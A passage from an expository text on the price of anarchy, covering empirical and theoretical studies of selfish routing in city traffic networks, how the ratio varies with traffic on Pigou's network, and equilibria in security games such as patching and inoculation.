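Youn, Jeong and Gastner (2007), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, computed the ratio on maps of the main roads in three cities, for trips between one origin and one destination in each. They modelled drivers' choices rather than observing them. The ratio peaked at about 1.30 in Boston, 1.24 in London and 1.28 in New York. The worst case for their delay functions, which had degree 10, is 3.51. Braess's paradox appeared in all three cities: closing any one of six streets in Boston, seven in London or twelve in New York would have reduced travel times at equilibrium.

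Data on actual trips are harder to interpret. *How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (Monnot, Benita and Piliouras, 2017) compared Singapore students' trips to school, recorded by sensors they wore for a week, with the best times from Google Directions. The recorded trips took 1.22 times as long as the best ones in light traffic and 1.11 times as long in heavy traffic. No plan could get everyone to school faster than nearly empty roads would allow, so 1.22 is a reasonable upper bound on the price of anarchy for these trips. The best times in heavy traffic already include the delays that travellers cause one another, so 1.11 is not a lower bound.

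The overall range also combines students on public transport, for whom the ratio was about 1, with those who went by car, for whom it was between 1.40 and 1.94. Of the students who always used the same kind of transport, 94% also kept to the same route. But the typical student took 4 minutes and 40 seconds longer than the fastest comparable classmate (leaving out the fastest themselves and the slowest 5%). If the fastest trip takes half an hour, that is about 16% longer, far above the 1% tolerance in the chain of roads.

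In *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues (2016) used traffic data from eastern Massachusetts to estimate where drivers were going and how they chose routes, then calculated the ratio from those estimates. Better estimates matter because the theoretical bounds are too far apart to plan with. According to *Routing Games in the Wild*, the difference between ratios of $4/3$ and 2.151 would be about 730,000 working hours a day in Singapore. *Data-Driven Models of Selfish Routing* (2020) proposes adding a natural property of real traffic to the models. This property rules out Pigou's network and may lower the theoretical bounds.

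The ratio also changes with the amount of traffic. If $F$ units travel over Pigou's two roads, the total travel time at equilibrium is $F^2$ when $F \le 1$ and $F$ when $F > 1$. The lowest possible total is $F^2$ when $F \le 1/2$ and $F - 1/4$ when $F > 1/2$.

| Traffic $F$ | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of anarchy | 1 | 1.13 | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1.05 |

Youn and colleagues explain this pattern for affine delays. In light traffic, fixed delays dominate both the social cost and the potential that drivers minimise. In heavy traffic, congestion dominates both. Minimising either quantity therefore gives nearly the same routes at both extremes, and the results differ most in between. The ratio returns to 1 in heavy traffic for polynomial delays in general, but *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) constructs parallel roads with other delay functions where the ratio stays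 above 1 at every level of traffic.

Cominetti, Dose and Scarsini studied the range in between in *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019). With affine delays and a single origin and destination, the ratio can peak only where the set of fastest routes changes, so a planner would need to check only a few levels of traffic. In Pigou's example, this change happens at $F = 1$, where the wide road becomes as fast as the narrow one. But *An Exact Counterexample to Affine-Like Price-of-Anarchy Shape in Quartic BPR Routing* (2026) shows that this pattern can fail for the degree-4 delays that planners normally use.

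In a network with many origins and destinations, the demand between each pair can change separately. Wang and colleagues proved that, for affine delays, the maximum price of anarchy over any region of demands with the same routes in use lies on the region's boundary. They also found that the optimum changes routes at exactly half the demand at which the equilibrium does. On Pigou's roads, for example, the planner starts using the wide road at $F = 1/2$, and drivers at equilibrium start using it at $F = 1$. They illustrated both results on Sioux Falls, a standard test network with 528 pairs of origins and destinations.

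### The same tests for security games

Most of this evidence comes from routing, but the point about constants is arithmetic and holds for any game. In the patching game with two companies, for example, the price of anarchy falls from 10 to 1.9 if each company also has unavoidable computing costs of 9.

The results about unstable worst cases hold for congestion games but not for the patching game. When neither company patches, one that patched alone would pay 11 instead of 10, so each strictly prefers not to patch. The stability margin is 0.1, which would limit the ratio to 2.17 in an affine congestion game, but here the ratio is 10. With 20 companies, patching is cheaper for a company only if each of the others patches with a probability above 0.886. If all the companies start with the same probability of patching, picked at random between 0 and 1, and then move towards the cheaper choice,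 they end up in the worst equilibrium nearly nine times out of ten.

In the inoculation game, Chatterjee and colleagues found that learning led to long-run costs above those of the worst equilibrium. Simulations in which players take turns, such as those by Kumar and colleagues and by Meier and colleagues, show equilibria that players can reach, but how often players reach each one depends on the starting point and the order of moves. Meier and colleagues always started with nobody protected.

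Cheng and Jiang's bounds do not cover security games, where a small tolerance for higher costs can matter far more. In Kunreuther and Heal's two-player model with $L = 1000$, $p = 0.1$ and $q = 0.2$, suppose protection costs 101. The only exact equilibrium is for neither player to protect, at a total cost of 560. But if both already have protection and tolerate paying 1% more than necessary, they keep it, and the total cost is 202. If protection costs 79, the only exact equilibrium is for both to protect, at a total cost of 158. Unprotected players who overlook savings of 0.4% could remain unprotected, at a total cost of 560. Near the prices where the equilibria change, such a small tolerance can change the social cost by a factor of about three.

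There is limited evidence on whether the worst case is typical. DiCicco and colleagues analysed the inoculation game on specific mathematical networks rather than over all networks. Kearns and Ortiz used real airline transfers, and Chan and colleagues used a real map of the internet, but both studies assumed the risks and prices. Those assumptions matter as much as the amount of traffic does in routing. On the star of 100 computers, the price of anarchy can be anywhere from 1 to about 50, depending on the price of protection. The bound that Zhang and Kapoor proved for epidemics does not return to 1 as the disease becomes more infectious. It reaches about 30 at $R_0 = 5$, though actual losses may be well below it.
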